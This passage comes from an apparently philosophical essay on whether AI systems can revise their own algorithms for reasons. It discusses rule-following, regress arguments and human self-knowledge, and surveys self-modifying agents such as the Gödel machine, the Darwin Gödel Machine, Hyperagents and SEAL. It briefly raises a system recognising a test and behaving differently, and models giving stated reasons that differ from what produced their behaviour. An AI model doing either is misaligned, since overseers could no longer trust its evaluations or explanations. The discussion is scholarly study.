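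If this is right, (1) does not support (2), because behaviour that an algorithm fully explains may also be explained by reasons. A given machine may still lack the second kind of explanation. Hooker and Kim say that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it. They compare it to a bad memory that keeps someone off a bridge without his ever considering why. They also think that some stated reasons are inadequate. They imagine an ambulance whose designer has entered a separate instruction for each route and hour, telling it to use the siren for patients who are not emergencies. The real reason in every case is that sirens get people there faster, and the long list of instructions hides this. When they wrote, networks that selected actions usually offered no reasons at all. Language models now offer them fluently, and Hooker's dialogue about the dishes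 would be easy to fake, so whether a model acts for reasons has to be judged largely on evidence about whether the reasons it states are the ones that produced its behaviour.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, suggest a way to test for this from outside. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On their reading, the difference lies in what people do when circumstances change, since someone who complies only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. One could therefore place an AI system in the majority in a democratic decision, then in the minority, and see whether it applies the same principles. This would be an experimental test of the precarious conformity Kant described, though they warn that a system might recognise the test and behave differently.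 They add that Kant thought people can never be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine. They do not think current systems have the capacities Rawls described.

Steady behaviour alone does not show that the clerk is acting for a reason. The temporary worker would follow his card through any postal crisis, even if doing so no longer served the card's purpose. Acting for a reason depends on whether behaviour keeps serving that purpose when circumstances change, which sometimes takes a different method.

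### Which rule does a computer follow?

All these accounts assume that there is a fact about which rule someone is following. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem for that assumption in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke turned it into a sharp puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Define an operation, "quus", as follows:

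x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus, an operation that matches addition on every sum you have ever done but gives 5 for this one. You might reply that you learned to add by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in a similar way. Saying that you were disposed to answer 125 doesn't show that you ought to have, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

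Kripke argued that pointing to a computer does not settle which rule is being followed, even though a calculator seems simply to add. The program on paper is more symbols that somebody has to interpret. The physical machine can handle only a finite range of numbers, and it can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to do. Seo and Thorson give much the same argument against trying to fix the meaning of a rule by writing it as code.

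Some small computers have a circuit that stores whole numbers in eight binary digits, so it can hold 0 to 255. When it adds 200 and 100 and drops the digit that doesn't fit, the result is 300 − 256 = 44. One engineer says that the circuit does ordinary addition and has made an error because the sum was too large. Another says that it correctly adds on a dial with 256 positions, as a clock with twelve hours gets from 10 to 3 in five hours. The engineers agree about every voltage, so to find out whether 44 is a mistake, they have to ask what the circuit is for.

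So "the machine only follows its algorithm" can mean that the machine is subject to laws of behaviour in Turing's sense, as the clerk may well be too. It can also mean that the machine follows a particular rule that determines whether its results are right or wrong. Which rule that is seems to depend partly on the people who made or use the machine, and nobody had the individual steps of a trained network in mind.

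Kripke's solution, which he presented as Wittgenstein's, appeals to other people. No fact about a person alone makes it true that she means plus, but we are entitled to say she does when her answers match what we expect. John McDowell replied that the puzzle arises only if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, whereas people learn to add by being brought up in a practice of adding. Seo and Thorson, who also appeal to a community, judged in 2022 that the language model GPT-3 was rule-governed but did not follow rules, because it had been trained on a fixed body of text, with no one questioning and correcting its usage as it learned. They allowed that a later machine might join in such exchanges. Users now regularly correct chatbots, and developers train them on people's ratings, so the verdict on GPT-3 may not apply to newer systems.

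The puzzle also affects the word "revise". The clerk's earlier lists all fit the rule "rank by arrival", but they fit "rank by arrival, unless the post is held up, and then by postmark" equally well. A colleague could insist that she never changed her rule and had only now met a case that the longer one covers. Critics argue the same way when they say that a program that does something clever must have been following a more complicated instruction all along. This argument can be made about any change by anybody, so it shows nothing about machines in particular. We can sensibly measure revision against a method that someone has stated, such as the "date of arrival" rule on the clerk's card, which she departed from.

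### What makes a reason the system's own

A critic may accept that a system responds to reasons but say that the reasons belong to its makers. Whose reasons they are might depend on where they came from, whether the system endorses them, or what role they play in controlling its behavior.

Hooker and Kim quote a definition by the AI researchers Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who say that autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". By this definition, the clerk's concern for fairness is not her own, because she adopted it from the office. Hardly anyone would have reasons of their own, since everyone's first standards come from their upbringing.

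A more careful version requires only the right kind of history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines Ann, a devoted philosopher, and Beth, an easygoing colleague. Their dean has brainwashers give Beth all of Ann's values overnight. Beth then approves of her new values and lives by them just as Ann does, yet they seem to be Ann's own in a way that they are not Beth's. This is good evidence that history can matter, but the problem seems to be that somebody overrode the values Beth already had. A newborn has no values to override, and neither does a network with random weights, so in this respect the first round of training is closer to upbringing than to brainwashing. Later training alters the tendencies that earlier training produced, so it might resemble Beth's brainwashing more closely, if those tendencies amount to values at all. Upbringing also tends to leave a child able to question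 what she learned, a present ability that one can check without knowing her history.

Kant wrote that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of foreign influences. He argued that a person who knew her judgement was directed from outside would attribute it to an impulse and not to her reason. On a natural reading, the requirement concerns why she holds a principle now, not where she got it, so a principle she learned at school meets it if she holds it because of the reasons in its favour.

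Korsgaard's condition is endorsement, which by itself is too easy to satisfy. Developers who can train a model to follow a rule can also train it to express approval of the rule. People's approval can also fail to affect what they do. A clerk may sincerely endorse fairness whenever anyone asks and still move her cousin up the list. Fischer and Ravizza instead require that the agent has come to take responsibility for the mechanism that produces her actions, which includes seeing herself as a fair target of praise and blame. This requirement suits a theory about whom to blame, but it has little to do with whether a change of method was a response to a reason.

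The right kind of control seems to matter most here. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire gave him a motive to let go and caused him to let go, yet he did not let go for that reason. A language model could similarly reach the right answer by accident. The message about the depot might contain the word "postmark", which makes that word more likely in the answer and so produces the correct list. One can rule this out by rewording the message without "postmark", or by keeping the word and removing the delay. If the method still changes exactly when the delay would make the old one unfair, then it changes because of how the delay bears on fairness. The reason is then as much the system's own as (2) requires, wherever its concern for fairness came from. Endorsement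 becomes more important when the standard itself is in question.

### Four kinds of revision

Premise (2) treats revising an algorithm for reasons as a single ability, but a system might be capable of one form and not another.

Local revision means changing a method within one task because of a reason against it. The clerk did this when she went by postmarks for that one district.

A revision is lasting if she keeps it for later tasks, for example by checking for postal delays before every ranking. If she kept only a note that read "northern district: use postmarks", it would outlast the backlog, and anyone who obeyed it would be back in the temporary worker's position with a new card. She has to keep the reason along with the method, so that she can apply the method to a strike elsewhere and drop it when the reason no longer holds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the capacities that make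 someone a person belong to her over a whole life, and they doubt that a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could be a person. A few minutes is still long enough for a local revision.

Revising the standard means changing the objective by which one judges methods. The clerk might doubt that serving people in order is fair, since those in the worst trouble often apply late because they are ill or have no fixed address. She proposes ranking by need instead. She can't reach this conclusion from the old standard alone, because ranking by need fails it. She relies on a belief she still holds, perhaps that everyone should have an equal chance of a decent home. Rawls's citizens, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe them, can likewise revise their view of what is worth pursuing on "reasonable and rational grounds". Those grounds have to come from what a person still accepts while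 doubting the rest.

A revision of any of these kinds is unprompted if nobody asked for it to be considered, though this is a matter of degree. Asking "Is anything wrong with this list?" gives away less than mentioning the late post, but it still suggests there may be a problem. Nobody gave the clerk either hint.

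## Whether people can revise their own algorithms

One reply to the objection is that people can't rework their basic procedures either. The clerk in the housing office had a good reason to switch to postmarks, but she never chose how her memory works or how much a week's delay matters to her. She changed one rule by relying on many others she left unchanged. If general intelligence requires reworking those too, people may not have it.

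### The regress

To give up her ranking rule for a reason, the clerk needs a way of weighing reasons that gives the delay more weight than the convenience of reading date stamps. She picked up most of it without noticing. Suppose we require her to have examined this method and to hold it for good reasons. To examine it, she needs a way of weighing the considerations for and against it. If she uses a second method, the requirement applies to that one too, and she needs a third. If she uses the original method to judge itself, any bias in it may well lead her to approve it. At some point she, like everyone else, has to rely on a way of weighing reasons that she has not independently examined.

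A related regress appears in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue from 1895. Achilles has a short argument from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he might accept all three premises without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He protests that logic would now force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise answers that whatever logic tells him is worth writing down, and this becomes E. Months later they are still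 adding premises, and the count has reached a thousand and one. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction, also called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

Achilles keeps writing down as a premise an inference that the Tortoise has to make. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, said that learning to infer is partly "learning to do something", beyond learning how statements are related. Similarly, a computer's table of instructions does nothing until an interpreter carries them out, and adding a row that reads "carry out these instructions" would not help if no interpreter were running.

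Carroll's regress is about applying a rule, and the clerk's is about having reasons for a rule. Both stop only when someone does something she didn't first reason her way to.

### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath thought people could revise any of their beliefs while relying on the others. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he wrote, "We are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea." They can never take it apart in dry dock and start again with the best materials. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who held that the basic records of observation, which both men called protocol sentences, need no verification. Neurath imagined a scholar writing with both hands at once, recording with his left that he saw nothing in the room but a table and with his right that he saw nothing but a bird. Science can't keep both records, so even an observation may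 have to be dropped, and Neurath thought the same of scientific laws. He held that people test each new sentence against those they already accept, and when there is a conflict they can reject the new sentence or change the others.

The sailors may be able to replace any plank at some time without ever being able to replace all the planks together. The regress rules out only replacing them all together and the demand that the sailors inspect every plank before they sail. People have even questioned modus ponens, the step that the Tortoise refused to take, which goes from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample, and he argued for it with ordinary reasoning of other kinds. Most philosophers still accept modus ponens, but they could consider his case without giving up everything else.

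The American philosopher W. V. Quine adopted Neurath's ship metaphor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers have an independent standpoint from which to judge the methods of science. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that real shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in dock. The objection is fair, and it suggests a better question about minds, which is whether so much depends on some parts that nobody can change them while using them.

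Neurath also described a sorting machine for sentences. The accepted laws and records act as its gears, and a bell rings when a new sentence contradicts them. Someone must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. Neurath said it made no difference who did so, since he wanted to show that science treats everyone's records alike. The objection to AI, however, depends on who makes the change, because it holds that people can revise their own algorithms but a computer needs an engineer to do it.

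### The dilemma

If the objection requires a system to rework all of its procedures at once, or to examine each one before relying on it, then neither machines nor people meet the requirement. Premise (3), that general intelligence requires this ability, would then imply that people lack general intelligence. Since people are the standard example of general intelligence, this is a good reason to reject (3). If the objection only requires a system to rework some of its methods, people meet the requirement, but machines might too. Premise (2), that current systems can't do this, then needs evidence about what those systems do.

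A critic could propose a standard in between, requiring that a system be able to revise any part of itself, though not all at once. People seem to have an advantage here. Learning keeps changing a person's brain, so perhaps none of her habits is permanent, whereas no conversation changes an ordinary model's weights. This difference matters because it affects how well a revision lasts. But people also have procedures that no reason can change. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. She can learn to distrust her eyes in such cases, but that adds a new method without changing the old one. A model with fixed weights could in principle do something similar with a saved note.

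To answer the dilemma, critics have to either say which methods a system must be able to revise or find a difference between people and machines that the dilemma doesn't account for, and several think there is one. The dilemma doesn't show that any machine can revise its methods for reasons.

### Organisms that make themselves

Jaeger traces the difference to how living things produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes the fats and proteins that form its membrane and the transporters in it. Proteins fold into working shapes only in suitable chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what crosses the membrane. Each process depends on the others and limits what they can do. In Jaeger's view, this mutual dependence gives an organism its own goal of staying alive and lets it keep building new constraints on its behaviour. An algorithm may surprise us, but its instructions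 and computing environment come from outside and stay as they are. On this view, the clerk's regress ends in a living body to which things matter, while a machine's ends in a specification someone else wrote.

Jaeger supports this with a regress of his own. Before an agent can solve a problem, it has to work out which features of the world are relevant. If it treats this as a search through possible answers, it has to decide what is relevant to that search, and so on. He thinks algorithms never face this difficulty, because someone has already defined their problems, while organisms face it all the time and cope. His example is a bacterium that tells food from poison by an evolved mechanism. But the bacterium, like a programmed machine, stops the regress with a procedure it neither chose nor examined.

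Jaeger grants that software can imitate much of this organisation. Programmers can create self-producing patterns on grids of simple cells, and in some formal systems a program's operations redefine its own rules. But he replies that mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others suggest that any such simulation must be incomplete, and that nobody builds current AI this way. The clerk doesn't control how her proteins fold, so even if Jaeger is right on both points, he would still have to show that the missing part is needed to revise a method for a reason, and not only to have goals of one's own.

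### Whether human thinking fits an algorithm

The dilemma treats both people and machines as followers of procedures. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) deny that anyone could write down the human procedure. They say that other animals respond by instinct to what passes a fixed filter, while people can deal with anything they sense and can adapt seemingly without limit. They think conversation shows this best, because a speaker who watches her listener's face adjusts her aims as well as her words. They argue that no known kind of mathematical model fits conversation, that nobody could collect enough examples to cover its variety, and that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. Since a computer can run only what people can model mathematically, they conclude that no computer could converse as people do, an ability they regard as necessary for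 general intelligence.

One of their mathematical arguments is that conversation lacks the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities for its next state don't depend only on its present state. What someone says now may depend on a promise made an hour ago. A program can avoid this problem by treating the whole record so far as its present state. A language model does this with its context, as long as the record fits. But the record leaves out faces, tones of voice and a shared upbringing, so their point about unspoken meaning is harder to answer.

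Their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extends the argument to the brain. Rapaport (2023) sets out this version in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* as follows. The brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. Nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of a complex system, so nobody can engineer such an intelligence.

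Rapaport replies that "cannot" may mean that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, he argues, but they support it with evidence for the weaker one. He compares their argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He contrasts it with Turing's work on the halting problem, which proved by contradiction that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. He also denies that AI has to copy the brain, since a program may get similar results in a different way. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and people still get by in a complicated world.

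Landgrebe and Smith could answer that their argument doesn't require perfection, because if nobody can model a conversation well enough to engineer one, a rough model will fail too. But how well rough models do is an empirical question, and the results have gone against Landgrebe and Smith. In 2019 they wrote that nothing close to an emulation of dialogue existed. By 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT could arguably produce suitable replies in any conversation, though without understanding them. He did not think it could do what the clerk did. He said such programs lacked, among other things, a real ability to revise beliefs, but added that nobody had shown this ability to be uncomputable.

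The first half of the dilemma applies to people even if human thinking follows no algorithm, because the regress doesn't depend on the clerk running a program. Anyone who changes a method for a reason has to weigh that reason somehow, and she can't have examined every way of weighing reasons first.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published a more exact argument that a mind can go beyond any fixed set of rules. It relies on formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system F that can do ordinary arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that in effect states "F does not prove G."

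Suppose F proves G. F includes enough arithmetic to check its own proofs, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G states that no such proof exists, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

Lucas argued that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a sentence like G, which the machine can't prove but "which we can see to be true" (quoted in Rapaport 2022, *Will AI Succeed?*). He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. If he is right, people, unlike machines, have a general ability to step outside a system once they see its limits.

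The standard reply is that the reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove that conditional statement too, but a second theorem of Gödel's shows that it can't prove its own consistency. To conclude that G is true, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may have good grounds for believing this about a textbook system, but Lucas needs an F that captures everything she could ever prove, and nobody has written such a system down or checked it for contradictions. If she is such a system, she can't prove her own consistency either. Her confidence in it would not be enough, since the logician Gottlob Frege was confident in the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

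Machines can also step outside a given system. Rapaport points out that a second computer could prove that the first one's G is unprovable and could "see" that it is true. We can build this second computer by adding to F the axiom that F is consistent, from which G follows. The new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, which a third can prove, and a programmer can automate adding the axioms. Lucas could respond that a person can outdo that program as well, but again she can do so only if she knows that the program is consistent.

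In 1951, in another passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing made a different concession, that for any machine there are questions it fails to answer and a mathematician could. But he thought a mathematician can't avoid mistakes if she is sometimes to find an entirely new method. People mostly revise their methods by guessing, trying out their guesses and later withdrawing some of them. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out for machines, because it limits only what a consistent system can prove, and a machine can be as fallible as a person who guesses.

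### How well people know their own reasons

People pass the more modest test only if they sometimes change their methods because of reasons. We usually check this by asking them, but psychologists have shown that their answers are less reliable than they seem.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had played a part when the researchers asked. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often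 have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In several studies, people who had only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

Critics replied that the questions were a poor way to find out what people know. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more accurately while working on a problem than when asked later why they did something. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly, through the order in which they looked at the stockings. A shopper who compared the pairs in turn and settled on the last could then sincerely cite its quality. This makes her denial about position more reasonable, but she was still wrong if she thought her pair was better made.

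In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations against their recorded choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when the researchers included people who only later claimed to have suspected something. In most of the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. One man, for example, praised the earrings of a woman he had rejected. The researchers found that these explanations differed little from explanations of real choices in detail,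 emotion or certainty.

This failure, known as choice blindness, also occurs with moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements people had rated. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

One can object that a choice between photographs matters little, and that some participants may have been too polite to complain. A more basic limitation is that participants in these experiments were explaining choices they never made. People's explanations of their real choices could still be mostly true, although it is worrying that the two kinds of explanation sound so alike. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013 and found that participants missed most of the swaps. Participants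 caught about 80% when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, which suggests that people can find out more about their own choices than they usually do.

So the clerk's own account is weak evidence that she acted because of the delay. A better test, for her or for a machine, would be to vary the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. People can't report their reasons without error, so it would be unreasonable to require a machine to do so. But human error doesn't excuse a machine whose stated reasons have nothing to do with its behaviour, because that machine would also fail the test of varying the facts.

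### How reliably people revise

People are capable of local revision, a change of method within one task, but habit often prevents it. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. The next few problems had the same solution. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people without the practice usually saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old method gives 42. Many of the practised group found no answer, although they could have filled the first jar and poured off 3.

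Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before these later problems. The warning reduced the effect but did not remove it. People revise their methods unprompted only some of the time, even when the better method is simpler and in plain view. Petrov's decision to report a malfunction is famous partly because another officer might well have relayed the alarm.

People are especially good at revising their methods in lasting ways, largely because they write methods down and teach them. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, which schools now teach to teenagers. But people can easily keep a method and forget what it was for, as the practised group did with the jars.

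People also revise their standards, though usually more slowly and not always for a reason. A participant who defends the reverse of her own moral opinion, for example, has changed her position because of a trick with a sheet of paper. When standards change for good reasons, other people have often supplied the reasons or pointed out the mistakes. Rapaport quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that scientists make their mistakes in public, hoping that others will help correct them. A critic who compares one model working alone with the whole history of science therefore asks more of the model than any single person could do.

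## AI systems that rewrite procedures

Several research groups have built AI systems that change procedures, sometimes including their own. These systems are the most direct evidence on premise (2), that current systems cannot rework their algorithms on the basis of the reasons for executing them. But "rewrites itself" can describe very different systems, such as one that proposes changes for engineers to judge and one that only tests changes engineers suggest. So for each system we need to know what changed, what proposed the change, what decided whether it was an improvement, and what the system could not alter.

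### The Gödel machine

The most thorough design exists only on paper. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search relies on axioms, statements that the program takes as given. They describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which states the goal. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

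u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and candidate rewrites. It can't predict which will succeed, so it divides its time according to an initial guess, a probability for each program. In round i, it runs every program whose probability p is at least 1/2ⁱ, for up to p × 2ⁱ steps. A program with probability 1/8 therefore first runs in round 3, for one step, and can run for up to 128 steps in round 10. Less promising programs start later and get less time, but each eventually runs.

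The search succeeds when a proof ends with a statement of this form:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)

A short checking routine then hands control to the rewrite. Keeping the present code would mean continuing to search, so the utility of keeping it already includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one, and this can be easy. For example, if a change doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use all its life, it is worth the moment needed to install it, whatever the exact rewards are.

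In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. It makes that small change to its plans and leaves the route for later.

This is literally revision for a reason. The utility function defines the code's purpose, and the proof shows that, given the facts, other code would serve that purpose better. The machine makes the change because it has found this proof. If the shops stayed open all night, the proof would fail and the machine would have no grounds to hurry. The design also avoids Achilles' problem with the Tortoise, because a routine acts when the right line appears in a proof.

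The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber included this rule to stop the machine from adopting a bogus goal that promises huge rewards. The rule would also prevent a change of standard like the clerk's move to ranking by need, which fails by the old standard.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, mainly because it must prove that a change is beneficial before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that for most changes to an AI system it is impossible in practice to prove a net benefit. Even a tool for running tests can confuse a program that writes code, if the tool was designed for a different setup. Schmidhuber admits that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, but he says that where no proof exists, people can't do much either. This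 reply is unconvincing, because people adopt most of their methods without proof and drop the ones that work badly. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until there were capable agents based on language models, and later designs such as Zhang and colleagues' dropped the requirement for proof.

The design shows that a machine could run an algorithm and also revise it for reasons. It doesn't refute (2), because (2) is about current systems and this machine hasn't been built.

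### An agent that edits its own scaffold

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error. Their Darwin Gödel Machine consists of coding agents, each a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The model's weights stay fixed, but the scaffold is itself code, so an agent can edit its own scaffold. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

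A run has 80 rounds. In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and proposes a feature that might help. It then adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent tries ten benchmark tasks first, and more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

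On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks used, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ordinary engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best attempt.

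The researchers tested whether self-modification and the archive both mattered. When the first agent made all the changes throughout a run, progress soon slowed. When each new agent replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive avoided this because the program could return to any earlier agent. On SWE-bench, the best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

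The changes also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. The first scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used in the run. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Zhang and colleagues note that the models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training, but this applies equally to the first and last agents, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

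This looks like revision for a reason when the parent reads about its failures and suggests a remedy, but the diagnosis it writes down may not be what produced the edit. The agent couldn't alter the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers had also written by hand the procedure that turned the logs into instructions for the next change.

### Revising the way of revising

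Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, try to remove that last limit. They point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine becomes better at improving itself only because its test tasks and its self-modification are both coding. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not make the system better at editing its own code. A second program could improve the part that makes the changes, but it would itself be fixed, and so would a third one above it. To avoid this regress, they put the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program, and let the part that makes changes edit all of it, including itself.

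The researchers tested the system on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scores used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, its score on unseen papers had risen from 0 to 0.710. On an unseen robot task, raising the body as high as possible, its score had risen from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers froze the part of the system that makes changes, the scores reached only 0 and 0.213.

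The improvement on papers looks larger than it was because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. The new system also roughly matched a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to both jobs by hand. That version scored 0.590 and 0.348, which is not significantly worse.

A better test is whether its new ways of making changes work on other jobs. The researchers moved evolved agents to a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the part that makes changes. Within 50 rounds, these agents typically produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original agent typically produced none that scored above 0. Moving only the part that makes changes gave 0.620, and moving only the part that does the task gave 0.100. So mainly the skill of improving agents carried over. The starting score of 0 again came from the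 wrong format, so some of this skill may just be knowing how to fix the format. The advantage also shrank with time. When both kinds of agent could keep changing every part of themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, not a significant difference.

The evolved agents had added code for comparing scores across versions and a memory for notes. According to one note, version 55 was 63% accurate on the papers but too harsh, accepting only a quarter of them, while version 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate. The note included a proposal to combine the two. According to a later note, the next attempt over-corrected, accepting 94% of papers, and was only 52% accurate. The following version therefore included explicit criteria for rejection. The reason for each change is kept in these notes along with the change, and the clerk also needs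 to keep her reasons if her revision is to help with the next postal strike.

Other systems besides *Hyperagents* also try to go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop using a measure of each agent's descendants as a whole. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that a change should be good for later changes too. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Metaⁿ, which instead repeatedly applies the same fixed operation to the problem solvers it has generated. Self-editing doesn't let a system compute anything that an unmodified program couldn't, but it can help the system make much better use of limited time.

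Even with hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the tasks and the scoring fixed, which they say made the experiments more stable and safer. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents, though they report early tests in which the system could revise it.

### A model that writes its own training data

These systems all leave the weights unchanged, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that changes them. The paper compares SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes in her own words before an exam.

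The model reads a short passage and, as instructed, lists several of its implications. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights using the passage and the list. Next, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer training loop runs this cycle with several lists and makes the model more likely to write lists like those that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write useful training data for itself.

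Before training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding implications the model had written itself raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

In a second experiment, a small model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples for training, for instance by rotating them, and which settings to use, such as the size of the training steps. In five attempts at each of eight test puzzles, its success rate rose from 20% (8 of 40) to 72.5% (29 of 40) after the outer loop. The researchers had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings people had found. So the experiment shows that the model can learn to choose good settings from given options, but not that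 it can invent a training method.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a system could in principle change itself by writing arbitrary code. In SEAL, however, the model can supply only data and settings, and a fixed procedure uses them to change the weights. The questions used to test whether a change helped also come from outside the model, paired with each passage.

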